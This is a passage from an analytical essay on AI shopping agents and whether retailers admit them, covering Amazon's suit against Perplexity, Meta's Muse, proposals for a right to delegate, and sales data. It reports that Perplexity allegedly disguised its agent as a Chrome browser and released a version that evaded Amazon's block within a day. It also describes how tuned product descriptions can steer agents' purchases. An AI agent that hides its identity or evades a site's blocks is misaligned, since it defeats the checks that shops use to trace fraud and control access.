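Buy for Me, an agent that visits other retailers' sites on behalf of Amazon's customers, is more awkward for Amazon. Some retailers told The Information that they thought Amazon was using bots to copy their listings, sometimes with out-of-date details. Amazon replied that the feature is an experiment to help sellers find new customers, and that retailers can opt out at any time. Amazon expects Meta to respect a shop's refusal, as Amazon's own system does, and also to give notice and operate openly. Retailers that learned of Buy for Me from their own listings might say Amazon didn't give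 them notice or operate openly.

Jassy's two conditions, a better experience and a fair exchange of value, are the clearest sign of mixed motives. A better experience could include better security, but a fair exchange of value is a commercial demand. Even if Meta fixed every security problem, it might still have to offer Amazon something in return. Glossy reported that a court also cited both customers' privacy and harm to Amazon's advertising business when it granted Amazon an early order against Perplexity. That order has since been overturned.

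A firm's reason for excluding AI agents affects how long it will keep them out. A firm concerned about safety will grant access when the safeguards work, but one protecting its advertising will do so when somebody pays enough or enough customers leave, and either could happen before the safeguards are ready. Amazon's block on agents is therefore weak evidence that it would wait for safeguards.

### Shops that cannot write their own terms

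A shop with six employees can't afford to build a gateway, write terms for agents and negotiate with Google, as Walmart can, so it will usually depend on the company that runs its online store. For many small merchants, that company is Shopify.

Shopify's policy has changed considerably in just over a year. In summer 2025, a search specialist noticed that Shopify's robots.txt file barred AI agents from completing checkout. The company's Ilya Grigorik called this a "formalization" of existing policy, according to the marketing software firm Admetrics, but some sellers saw it as the start of a crackdown. MediaPost's *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents* claimed that both companies were keeping out rivals to agents they were developing themselves.

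By September 2026, Shopify and Amazon were on opposite sides. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) contrasts Shopify, which welcomed Muse, with retailers such as Amazon that want to keep "human eyeballs" to sell to advertisers. Shopify sells software and payment services to merchants, so it gains when they sell more, whether a person or an agent places the order. Its earlier restriction may have been meant to steer agents towards routes it had approved, or it may have changed its mind as agents became popular. Shopify moved from restricting agents to admitting them much faster than Amazon has.

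Small merchants benefit when a platform such as Shopify manages agents' access, because it can employ security staff and negotiate with Meta on behalf of shops that Meta would not approach individually. But the merchants give up much of the decision. If the platform opens to agents too early, a very large number of shops open with it, and a flaw in its shared checkout could expose all of them at once. The view that firms will keep control may therefore hold for large retailers and platforms, but many of the shops that bear the consequences never had that control.

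Most merchants are also not ready to give agents broad access. PYMNTS cites a survey in which only 15% of merchants had product data that agents could read. This delay has little to do with caution and could end quickly if platforms prepare the data for merchants.

### Agents that come back through the browser

A firm controls access only if its refusals keep agents out, and they often have. After OpenAI and Google released browser agents in 2025, many websites treated them as bots and blocked them, and most commerce and AI companies gave up on sending agents to shop the way people do, according to The Information. Muse revived the idea, but Amazon began blocking it less than two weeks after its launch. The Grok Bot user found that the bot could no longer open Amazon's site.

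These agents were well known, and not all of their makers were trying to hide them. DoNews reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser to avoid detection. If such disguises work, a ban stops only the agents that identify themselves. Agent providers then have a reason not to identify their agents, which makes fraud harder to trace and prevents shops from setting a separate rate limit for agents.

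Some agents are also harder to detect than others. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so its visits come from a data centre, unlike most shoppers' visits. An agent in a browser on the customer's computer uses the customer's connection and often their login. Amazon can spend heavily on telling agents from customers, but a small shop may never know that an agent placed the order.

Walmart and Home Depot have a better answer to disguised agents than a ban, because they offer agents something in return for identifying themselves. An agent that identifies itself to Walmart gets a faster route than the ordinary website and a lower risk of being suddenly blocked. But if the approved route omits a function that customers want, such as changing a delivery address, an agent provider may use that route for buying and the browser for everything else. Walmart would then control purchases made through the approved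 route, but the agent would keep broad access to the rest of the account.

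## The view that users have a right to send an agent

An Amazon customer can buy detergent by hand in any browser on any computer, but if they send Meta's Muse agent to buy it, Amazon blocks the agent. Some people think this wrongs the customer, whatever Amazon's reasons. They think the greater danger is that agents will get too little access, because firms will shut out software that could save people time and help them leave services that treat them badly.

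Pattison and colleagues, whose fields include philosophy, law and computer science, make the fullest case for this view. They complain that firms treat an agent that shops for one customer as if it were a scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk, usually for its owner's profit. They propose three principles to replace that practice.

### Delegation, transparency and proportion

Under the delegation principle, if you are entitled to use a service, you may normally send an authorised agent to use it for you. The agent needs no right of its own, because it is exercising yours. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient, since a hospital that ignored the relative would be ignoring the patient.

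An obvious objection is that businesses routinely refuse human stand-ins. For example, a gym member can't send a friend to use the membership. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something they would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an agent would never have bought a membership.

That is true of the software but less clearly true of the company that runs it, which might earn commissions or learn what millions of people buy. The principle partly addresses this by requiring an agent to stay within the task its user set, which rules out also collecting training data for its maker. Commissions are harder to rule out, because the company can earn them while the agent stays within the task.

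Both sides would have to be transparent. Platforms would have to disclose which agents they block and why, so that customers could take their business elsewhere. Agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for, but on pages that a person could read anonymously, an agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it.

Under the third principle, proportional restriction, a platform could restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk. The evidence could come from past incidents or from safety tests, so a shop wouldn't have to wait for an accident. The restriction would also have to pass three tests:

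1. It serves its stated aim.
2. No milder measure would achieve that aim.
3. Its costs don't outweigh its benefits.

Amazon's block on Muse shows how this might work. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' passwords. Blocking an unidentified agent serves security, and the transparency principle would allow it. But if Muse identified itself and Amazon still refused it, the block would probably fail the second test, since Walmart manages the same risks with separate profiles and spending limits.

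Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud and other people's privacy as grounds for restricting agents. They also accept that some places, such as support groups, may need to stay human-only. They reject restrictions that protect a platform's competitive position or keep customers' data locked in.

A right to send an agent is broad by default. A customer can read years of order history, change the delivery address and keep an account open indefinitely, so presumably the customer's agent could too. The firm would have to justify each limit. Where it couldn't, access would be narrower only if agent providers offered narrower permissions and customers chose them.

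### Whether firms can keep agents out

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion but focuses more on what firms can prevent than on what customers deserve.

Interoperability is the ability of different systems to exchange and use each other's information. It has always been expensive, because programmers had to write and maintain a separate connection for each pair of services. Large platforms also had a reason to avoid it, since users are less likely to leave if they can't take their contacts and records with them.

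Marro and Torr argue that agents weaken both barriers. An agent can read the documentation for two APIs and write the code that translates between them, so connecting them takes little work. If a platform offers no API, the agent can use the pages meant for people, and the platform can't easily prevent this. On WebArena, a set of test tasks on websites, the best agents' success rate rose from about 9% in March 2023 to 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people.

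Marro and Torr call this kind of interoperability "effectively unavoidable". The scores don't fully support that claim, because they measure whether an agent can use a website, and a site's owner may still be able to detect a competent agent and block it.

Amazon's attempts to block AI agents have had mixed results. On 19 August 2025, it introduced a technical barrier against Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier within 24 hours. Muse's users, by contrast, ran into a pop-up. Comet runs on the customer's computer, while Muse connects from Meta's cloud, which makes it easier to detect. Marro and Torr are therefore probably right about agents on customers' computers and too confident about other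 agents.

They don't think the result would be safe if left alone. Web pages have no standard way to state what an agent may do there or how often, and they worry that this will lead site owners to ban agents. They propose that each agent carry a signed document listing its permissions and rate limits. A checker would compare every action with the document before the agent took it, and another system would stop or reverse any violation that got through. The checker is the hard part because it has to work quickly and raise few false alarms.

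Marro and Torr also warn that customers who escape the platforms could become dependent on an agent provider instead. A provider with enough users could bargain hard with shops and favour those that paid it. Marro and Torr regard all these problems as solvable but do not say how soon, and the outcome of a race depends on the timing.

### Server costs, lost advertising and crowds of agents

Pattison and colleagues answer a long list of objections, some more convincingly than others.

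Supporters of this view have a good answer on server costs. A platform could still limit or charge for traffic that strained its systems, as long as the limit reflected a real cost. Most of the present load also comes from other programs. By one estimate from 2025, programs that gather training data for AI models, which the delegation principle wouldn't protect, produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents sent by users. But a platform can tell the two apart only if honest agents identify themselves, so this answer relies on identity checks that many sites don't yet have.

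Advertising is a harder case for this view. Pattison and colleagues point out that people are already allowed to use ad blockers, and they regard an agent as much the same. They also find complaints about lost advertising unconvincing from big platforms that publishers accuse of taking their readers. That is a fair criticism of the platforms, but it doesn't help a small publisher that depends on adverts. Ad blockers are also tolerable partly because many people don't use them. If most visitors sent agents, there might be few people left to see the adverts.

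Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could make tiny payments for what they read, but admit that they have no complete plan. Such a plan would have to address how much firms could charge. The hypothetical marketplace that earned $3 on an order and $4 from adverts, for example, might respond to a law requiring it to admit agents by charging them $4 an order to replace the lost advertising revenue. A fee that high could keep agents out almost as effectively as a ban, and a regulator would have to decide whether it was a fair price or a disguised refusal.

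A small incident on Wikipedia illustrates the objection about dangerous behaviour. In March 2026, TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing and writing Wikipedia articles. Volunteers noticed, the agent said it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. One such agent is a nuisance, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers. Pattison and colleagues think the ban was proportionate. Their principle also lets a platform act on evidence about a whole class of agents, so Wikipedia wouldn't have to show that each one was harmful.

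This works less well for failures nobody has seen before, such as many agents making the same mistake at once. The first shop affected would have no past incidents to cite, and Pattison and colleagues don't accept speculative worries as grounds for blocking agents. The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in May is based on the opposite assumption, that agents may behave unexpectedly until standards mature. The two positions differ on who has to prove their case while evidence is scarce.

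Pattison and colleagues reply that they are defending only agents that carry verified credentials, stay within a defined scope and owe their users a duty of loyalty. But according to the race argument, most of these safeguards are likely to arrive late. Few agents may yet qualify for a right limited to those that meet these conditions, and extending the right sooner would leave the objection unanswered.

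### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American test of these ideas began on 4 November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in San Francisco. Amazon's central accusation was that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon called this trespass and said that using "code rather than a lockpick" made it no less unlawful. Payments Dive quoted Perplexity's reply that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor".

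Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. Chesney reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorization even if the customer had given permission. Two appeal judges suspended the order eight days later, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

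Digital rights groups then took Perplexity's side. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed another brief together, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

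On 4 August, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction. The panel started from the wording of the CFAA, which applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. On that reading, the assistant is a tool and can't be the one who accesses Amazon, so only Perplexity or the customer could be.

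Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the judges decided who accesses Amazon by looking at how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The customer's browser then contacts Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's directly, the judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, with Perplexity's help. They distinguished an older case that Facebook had won against Power Ventures, because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

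The judges also worried that Amazon's broad reading of the CFAA might make criminals of ordinary people who use agents, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. They found its argument that the assistant might not choose the best product or price weak and abstract. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

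From a shop's point of view, the route the data takes is an odd basis for the distinction. Perplexity's model chooses which button to click whether or not the instructions pass through the customer's laptop, and a customer who asks for detergent has decided very little about how the agent gets it. The judges seem to have recognized this problem, because they said the result might be different if an agent had more autonomy or a company had more control over its agent.

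### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling was about a temporary order, so the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. The law firm ZwillGen notes that they did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost the required $5,000. It is therefore still undecided at the appeal level whether Chesney is right that an agent needs permission from both the customer and the platform.

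The Ninth Circuit also left Amazon free to use other laws. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman notes that the court confirms in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If it is the customer who accesses Amazon, the customer may also be the one who breaks its rules. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue its own users.

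A shop has little to gain from suing its customers, but it could close their accounts. According to Pattison and colleagues, an executive at the social network X has already threatened to ban users who try this kind of automated access.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

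Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges, and that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The dispute about the facts matters because the August decision depended heavily on how Comet works.

Muse may get less help from the decision than Comet did. Because Muse runs in Meta's cloud, a court could find that Meta itself accesses the shop. Cooley warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't relay their requests through the customer's computer. This gives agent providers a reason to move their agents onto customers' computers, where they are also hardest for shops to detect.

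The decision makes it harder for Amazon to punish Perplexity under hacking law, but it doesn't give even Comet a right to access Amazon's site. Amazon can still look for a technical way to keep the assistant out.

### A legal duty to admit agents

American courts themselves are unlikely to create a duty for platforms to admit users' agents. In a 2004 case about Verizon's telephone network, the Supreme Court affirmed that a company generally has no duty to help its competitors. Pattison and colleagues expect platforms to rely on that decision.

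They see more promise in narrower claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could act against a platform that sold subscriptions as full access while secretly blocking subscribers' agents. Competition law might also apply to a platform that changed its site only to shut out rival agents. The precedent is a case in which the medical company C.R. Bard redesigned its biopsy gun so that other firms' needles no longer worked. The change did nothing else useful, and a court treated it as anticompetitive.

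A general right would need a new law. On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a draft of one, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. It is now Senate bill S. 5051. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again.

Pattison and colleagues say the draft is very close to their own proposals. The bill centres on a right of delegation. It would also require nondiscriminatory interfaces. Without them, a platform could admit outside agents but give its own agent a faster or fuller connection. Amazon, for example, would be tempted to do this to promote Alexa for Shopping.

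Agent providers would take on duties in return. The bill provides for registration with the FTC and for standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes many of the technical standards American companies use. A register could help firms check unfamiliar agent providers, and common standards would mean that each platform did not have to create its own security test. The bill does not specify who bears the losses when an agent makes a mistake.

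European law offers parts of this right. Marro and Torr mention that the General Data Protection Regulation lets people export their personal data in a form that other software can read, and that the Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones. The Digital Markets Act also lets customers of the biggest platforms authorise another company to receive their data continuously. An agent might use that provision to read a customer's order history, but none of the three provisions would entitle it to place an order.

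### How a duty to open would change the race

The race argument assumes that each firm can choose when to open its services to agents. A legal duty to admit them takes that choice away, which could make the outcome better or worse.

In the earlier example, competition led both shops to open early. Each ended up $2.5 million worse off than if both had waited, and outsiders faced $15 million of expected losses. A law that required both to open, and did nothing else, would have the same result.

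But a law can attach conditions. Suppose it also required the $3 million of security work that cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. Each shop would then be $3.5 million worse off than if both had waited, but outsiders' expected losses would fall from $15 million to $3 million, and the total cost to everyone from $20 million to $10 million. Neither shop would do the work by choice, because it costs a shop more than it saves, but under the law neither could gain an advantage by skipping it.

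Waiting would still be cheaper than either, unless agents brought new sales or convenience worth more than $10 million. Supporters of a right to send an agent think the benefits are far larger, but the example can't show whether they are right.

The benefit also depends on timing. If the duty began before NIST finished its standards, even careful firms would have to open their services with only weak safeguards in place. Choi's model suggested that hospitals might sensibly reduce agents' access as the agents became more capable, but a right of delegation would prevent this unless a hospital could prove a concrete risk.

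If agents that identified themselves were guaranteed access, there would be less reason to disguise them, and firms could more easily set rate limits and trace fraud.

A platform that still wanted to keep agents out could try to use the security conditions to do so, for example by taking a year to approve each agent provider. The law would therefore need to set both a standard and a deadline for approval, and have someone other than the platform decide whether an agent had met the standard.

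## How much business AI agents bring

The race argument holds only if agents bring, or will soon bring, so much business that firms would lose too much by turning them away. Published figures often lump together three kinds of use. A chatbot can show a shopper a link to click, leaving the shopper to make the purchase. An agent can complete the purchase itself. Or an employee can use an agent in business software that the employer already pays for.

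A boom in referrals puts little pressure on firms to grant broad access, because chatbots only need to read their product pages.

### Visits from chatbots

A November analysis by the consultancy Bain found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic (cited in Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Bain's *Agentic AI in Retail* reports that AI supplies up to a quarter of referrals for some retailers, but that figure is about a year old.

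The two numbers are compatible because referrals from other sites are only one way customers reach a shop. Many type in its address or come from a search engine. If 30,000 of a shop's million visits are referrals and a quarter of those come from AI, then AI accounts for 7,500 visits, or 0.75% of the total.

According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), clicks from AI tools to American retail sites on Cyber Monday rose 91% in a year and 1,373% in two years. These percentages imply about 770 visits in 2025 and 1,470 in 2026 for every 100 in 2024. On that scale, visits rose by about 670 in the first year and 700 in the second, so Cyber Monday growth was closer to steady than explosive.

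Shopify's *AI and organic search are doing different jobs* (2026) reports that its merchants' visits and orders from AI tools both roughly tripled in the year to the second quarter. Unpaid search results still sent the merchants more visitors than all the AI platforms Shopify tracked combined.

People who arrive from a chatbot are more likely to buy than other visitors. On Cyber Monday, their visits were 72% more likely to end in a purchase, compared with 17% a year earlier, and brought in 103% more revenue each. Adobe had put the gap in purchase rates at 42% in March (eMarketer, *AI is growing quickly as a retail referral channel*) and 90% in September (Sugue, 2026, *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*). The gap may have been smaller on Cyber Monday than in September because most people visiting a shop on a day of big discounts intend to buy something.

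These percentages don't measure how many extra sales chatbots create. Someone who has compared five laptops in a chat is close to a decision before clicking, and might have bought the same laptop from the same shop without the chatbot. Even if every sale were extra, the total would be modest. If 1% of visits came from AI and each brought in twice the usual revenue, AI would account for about 2% of a shop's online sales.

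Adobe sells analytics and software for AI agents, Shopify sells a plan that puts merchants' products in front of AI tools, and Bain sells advice. All three gain when retailers take AI seriously, so they have a reason to stress growth rates and conversion rates. Bain and Shopify also report that the total is still small, which is more believable because it goes against their interest.

### Purchases that agents complete

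Many people have signed up for Muse, Meta's AI agent, which can shop. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But Muse is free, and people who open an account may not let it spend their money.

The best public figure on spending comes from Stripe, whose digital wallet, Link, lets agents make payments. Stripe recorded $20 million of orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) takes this figure from The New York Times and compares it with the $40 billion of payments that Stripe processed over the same period in 2025. Unless Stripe's total shrank this year, agents accounted for at most $1 of every $2,000 it processed.

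Stripe probably misses some agent purchases, because browser agents can pass for ordinary customers. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) gives a looser upper limit for all agents, less than 1% of transactions over the holiday weekend.

Growth is harder to judge. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* that spending through agents was 95% higher that day than on the previous Friday, and that a third of the shoppers who used an agent were doing so for the first time. Nearly everyone spends more on Black Friday, so the comparison is weak evidence that agent use is growing. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, calls this a "three-month-old technology" and says that people who try it seem to come back, but Stripe earns money from payments and so has a reason to be optimistic.

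Surveys suggest that people want help with choosing more than paying. Bisaha (2026) reports in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* that the National Retail Federation found 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI to shop over the Thanksgiving weekend. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle their transactions.

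Some published sales figures are much larger. Before the holidays, Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion of the world's $357 billion in Cyber Week spending, more than a fifth. Chatbots send shops so few visitors that most of this must come from elsewhere, presumably from tools such as retailers' own assistants and product recommendations. Sales from those tools give a shop a reason to buy better software for its own site, but no reason to admit anyone else's agent.

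The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that brands with AI shopping agents increased their sales 69% faster than traditional retailers. These brands may also be richer, newer or better at selling online, so the agents may not have caused the faster growth.

### Why ChatGPT stopped taking orders

OpenAI's Instant Checkout was the largest early test of whether people would buy through an AI system. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in September 2025 with American sellers on Etsy, and that OpenAI planned to add more than a million Shopify merchants, including Skims and Glossier. OpenAI would collect a 4% fee on each sale, according to Hospitality Net's *OpenAI’s Commerce Repositioning*.

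Almost none of those merchants had joined by March 2026, when OpenAI retired Instant Checkout. Shopify counted about a dozen, including some selling through other AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. On 4 March, a Walmart executive called the feature "a very temporary moment in time", Retail Insight Network reported.

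ChatGPT went back to helping people choose products. By late March, seven large retailers, including Target, Sephora and Best Buy, were giving it product information through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, but customers paid on the retailers' own sites, according to The Keyword. Some retailers also built apps inside ChatGPT, and Forrester found that most of these apps sent buyers to the retailer's site to pay.

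There were so few shops to buy from that low sales alone don't prove customers weren't interested. How often people used the buy button when they had one is better evidence. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts this rate below 1%, against an industry average of 3–4%, but doesn't make clear where the number comes from. The comparison is also a little unfair, because someone who visits a shop is more likely to want to buy than someone asking a chatbot about running shoes.

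In March 2026, Forrester asked regular users of chatbots and similar tools in the United States, Britain and Canada what they use them for. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that asking general questions and researching products were the most common uses, and buying something inside the tool was the least common. Together with Adobe's figures, this suggests that many people are happy to choose a product in a chatbot but would rather buy it directly from the retailer.

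The episode also suggests that shops didn't yet have a strong fear of losing customers if they failed to connect. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, more than any shopping agent has now, yet OpenAI couldn't get more than a handful of Shopify merchants selling through it in five months. Technical delays at OpenAI or Shopify may explain part of the shortfall, but merchants desperate for access would probably have complained loudly about them.

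OpenAI tried another approach in November 2026, when it introduced Wallet, which connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. A tool that pays with an ordinary card could depend less on merchants signing up one by one. If so, the next test of demand will depend less on whether merchants join and more on whether they block the agents.

### What makes an agent choose a seller

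Even a small number of agents could put pressure on firms if the agents strongly favoured the sellers that gave them access first. Researchers have begun to test how agents choose, mostly in simulated markets.

Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a market in which AI agents acted for 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and builders. A customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers ran the market with several models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them tended to accept the first offer without waiting for others, which made a fast response worth 10 to 30 times as much as better quality.

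If real shopping agents behave this way, they would directly reward weak safeguards, though nobody intends it. A shop that checks an agent's identity, limits its requests or asks the customer to approve a quote will answer more slowly than a shop that does none of this. But these are 2025 models, and an agent provider could fix much of the problem by telling its agent to collect three offers before choosing.

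*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models choose products on a single mock shopping site, randomly varying each product's position on the page and details such as its price and rating. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, tended to choose products in the top row, but the column they favoured differed from model to model. They chose products labelled "sponsored" less often and products endorsed by the site more often. When another AI system made small changes to a product's description to suit these preferences, the product's sales could rise substantially.

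Because agents tend to avoid sponsored products, they may reduce the revenue of a marketplace that relies on advertising, even when they do look at the adverts. Bain, citing research from Columbia and Yale, says that agents also give heavy weight to the number of reviews and the average rating. That would favour established sellers with thousands of reviews, even if they are slow to give agents broad access, as long as agents can read the reviews.

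Neither experiment compared a shop that agents could easily buy from with one that was harder for them to use. The closest evidence comes from Shopify, which gives AI tools structured product data through its Catalog. Shopify reports that shoppers who came from a tool using this data were twice as likely to buy as those whose tool used copied pages or other companies' feeds. Shopify has an interest in reporting this, but the result is plausible because copied pages are more likely to show an old price or a sold-out product.

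Amazon provides a rough test of what happens when a firm blocks AI agents. Up to January 2026, the share of visits that came from AI tools was rising across American retail, with Amazon the notable exception, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited by Arthur D. Little. Blocking does seem to reduce a shop's referrals. But Amazon mainly stopped bots from reading its site, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside agents aren't what slowed its advertising growth.

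Agents may also direct more purchases to shops that pay the agent's developer. Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover the cost of running Muse with fees on the purchases Muse makes. This gives Meta a reason to steer Muse towards shops where it can complete an order. None of these studies shows that Muse favours such shops, but if it did, a shop that offered only read access could lose sales even with the best price.

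Current agents also make too many mistakes to benefit anyone reliably. In autumn 2026, Visa told 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and each agent made 15 attempts. Only 57% of the 330 attempts led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the customer wanted or didn't ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Visa wants agents to use its cards, so it had little reason to understate their performance.

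### Business software

Agents could put a different kind of pressure on business software firms. A company might switch to a rival's sales software if its employees' agents can't use the software it already pays for, though it won't buy more just because they can.

Public figures give little indication of how strong this pressure is. Salesforce said that its own AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in its latest quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). A task could be anything from summarising an email to closing a customer's complaint. The figure shows that companies use AI inside Salesforce's software, but not that they insist on bringing their own agents.

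*5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) reports that Salesforce also promoted a product called Claudeforce in September as part of a deepening partnership with Anthropic. This looks more like choosing a partner than giving access to any agent a customer might send.

### Preparing for customers who haven't arrived

In the race argument's inequality, G is the extra profit from opening early. Suppose a retailer sells $1 billion online a year and keeps five cents of each dollar as profit. If agents placed the same share of its orders as Stripe recorded, they would bring in $500,000 of sales and $25,000 of profit. Even if the retailer would otherwise lose all of those orders, the profit might not pay for one programmer to build the interface.

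The forecasts are much larger. Briggs (2026) reports Bain's estimate that purchases made entirely by agents could reach $300 billion to $500 billion a year in the United States by 2030, or up to a quarter of online sales. At a quarter of sales, the same retailer would have $250 million of sales and $12.5 million of profit at stake each year. A consultancy's forecast is weak evidence about 2030, but it can still change what firms do in 2026 if their executives believe it.

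Large general retailers seem to be acting on such expectations. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told Wall Street analysts in November that agents accounted for only a small amount of sales, but that it was important for Target to be "at the forefront" of changes in how people shop. The head of Kohl's also called the business small but promising. Neither company is losing many sales to more open rivals yet, but both want to keep investors from thinking they have fallen behind.

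Sellers of electronics and other products that people research carefully have more immediate reasons to act. Shopify found that in categories where buyers compare specifications, visitors from AI tools were about twice as likely to buy as visitors from search engines. A camera shop whose website chatbots can't read may already be losing customers, but publishing accurate product data would solve that problem without giving agents broad access.

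According to AiSeek's *Bain finds specialists can outpace market share in AI shopping answers* (2026), 27 of the 100 largest American retailers now have their own AI assistants. Bain found that customers say they trust a retailer's own agent three times as much as an outside one to complete a purchase. These retailers can therefore respond to interest in AI shopping and still keep other companies' agents out.

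Agent providers are probably under the most pressure now. Meta has to pay for millions of free Muse accounts, and it can't earn fees from shops that turn Muse away. For the moment, that puts large retailers in a strong position to demand identification, spending limits and narrow permissions.

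## What happened when firms opened APIs to outside software

Retailers facing AI agents are in the same position as some websites about 25 years ago, when outside programs began to use pages meant for people. In 2000, businesses that sold through eBay could use listing tools from companies such as Andale and AuctionWatch. These tools relied on eBay's web forms, as Directions on Microsoft's *The eBay API and SOAP* (2001) explains, so a change to the forms could break them. eBay wanted the extra business, and that November it launched an API.

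Other early APIs had different purposes. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, offered one from its launch in February 2000 because companies needed to share data among their business applications, according to API Evangelist's *History of APIs* (2011). Amazon's 2002 API let other websites link to its products and send it buyers. It attracted more than 25,000 users in its first year (Benzell, Hersh and Van Alstyne, *How APIs Create Growth by Inverting the Firm*, 2023). Twitter opened its API in September 2006, partly because people were already scraping its site (API Evangelist, 2011).

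By opening APIs, eBay and Twitter partly replaced unofficial access with access they could measure and limit. Walmart is trying to do much the same with browser agents. But an API gives a firm this control only if the firm designs the keys well, and Twitter at first used each user's password as the key.

### Passwords and the origin of OAuth

In 2006, you let an app post on Twitter for you by giving it your username and password. The app could then do anything you could. If you stopped trusting it, you had to change your password, which also cut off every other app you had given it to.

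Google, Yahoo, AOL and the photo site Flickr had each already built a safer system than password sharing, but few developers had time to support them all, so many asked users for their passwords. *Announcing OAuth 1.0 Public Draft 1* (Messina, 2007) presented OAuth as a single standard that any site could adopt. Messina compared it to a valet key, which lets an attendant park your car but not open the boot. Similarly, a program might check your email without being able to write to everyone in your address book.

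Twitter's engineers helped create OAuth, but Twitter was slow to require it. In June 2008, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *OAuth for Google Data APIs* that the company was a serious offender for encouraging people to share passwords. Twitter announced the switch to OAuth in December 2009 and then moved its deadline from June to August 2010, Computerworld reported. In the final weeks, it pushed developers to switch by cutting the limit for apps that still used passwords in steps from 150 requests an hour to 15. Apps that used OAuth could make 350.

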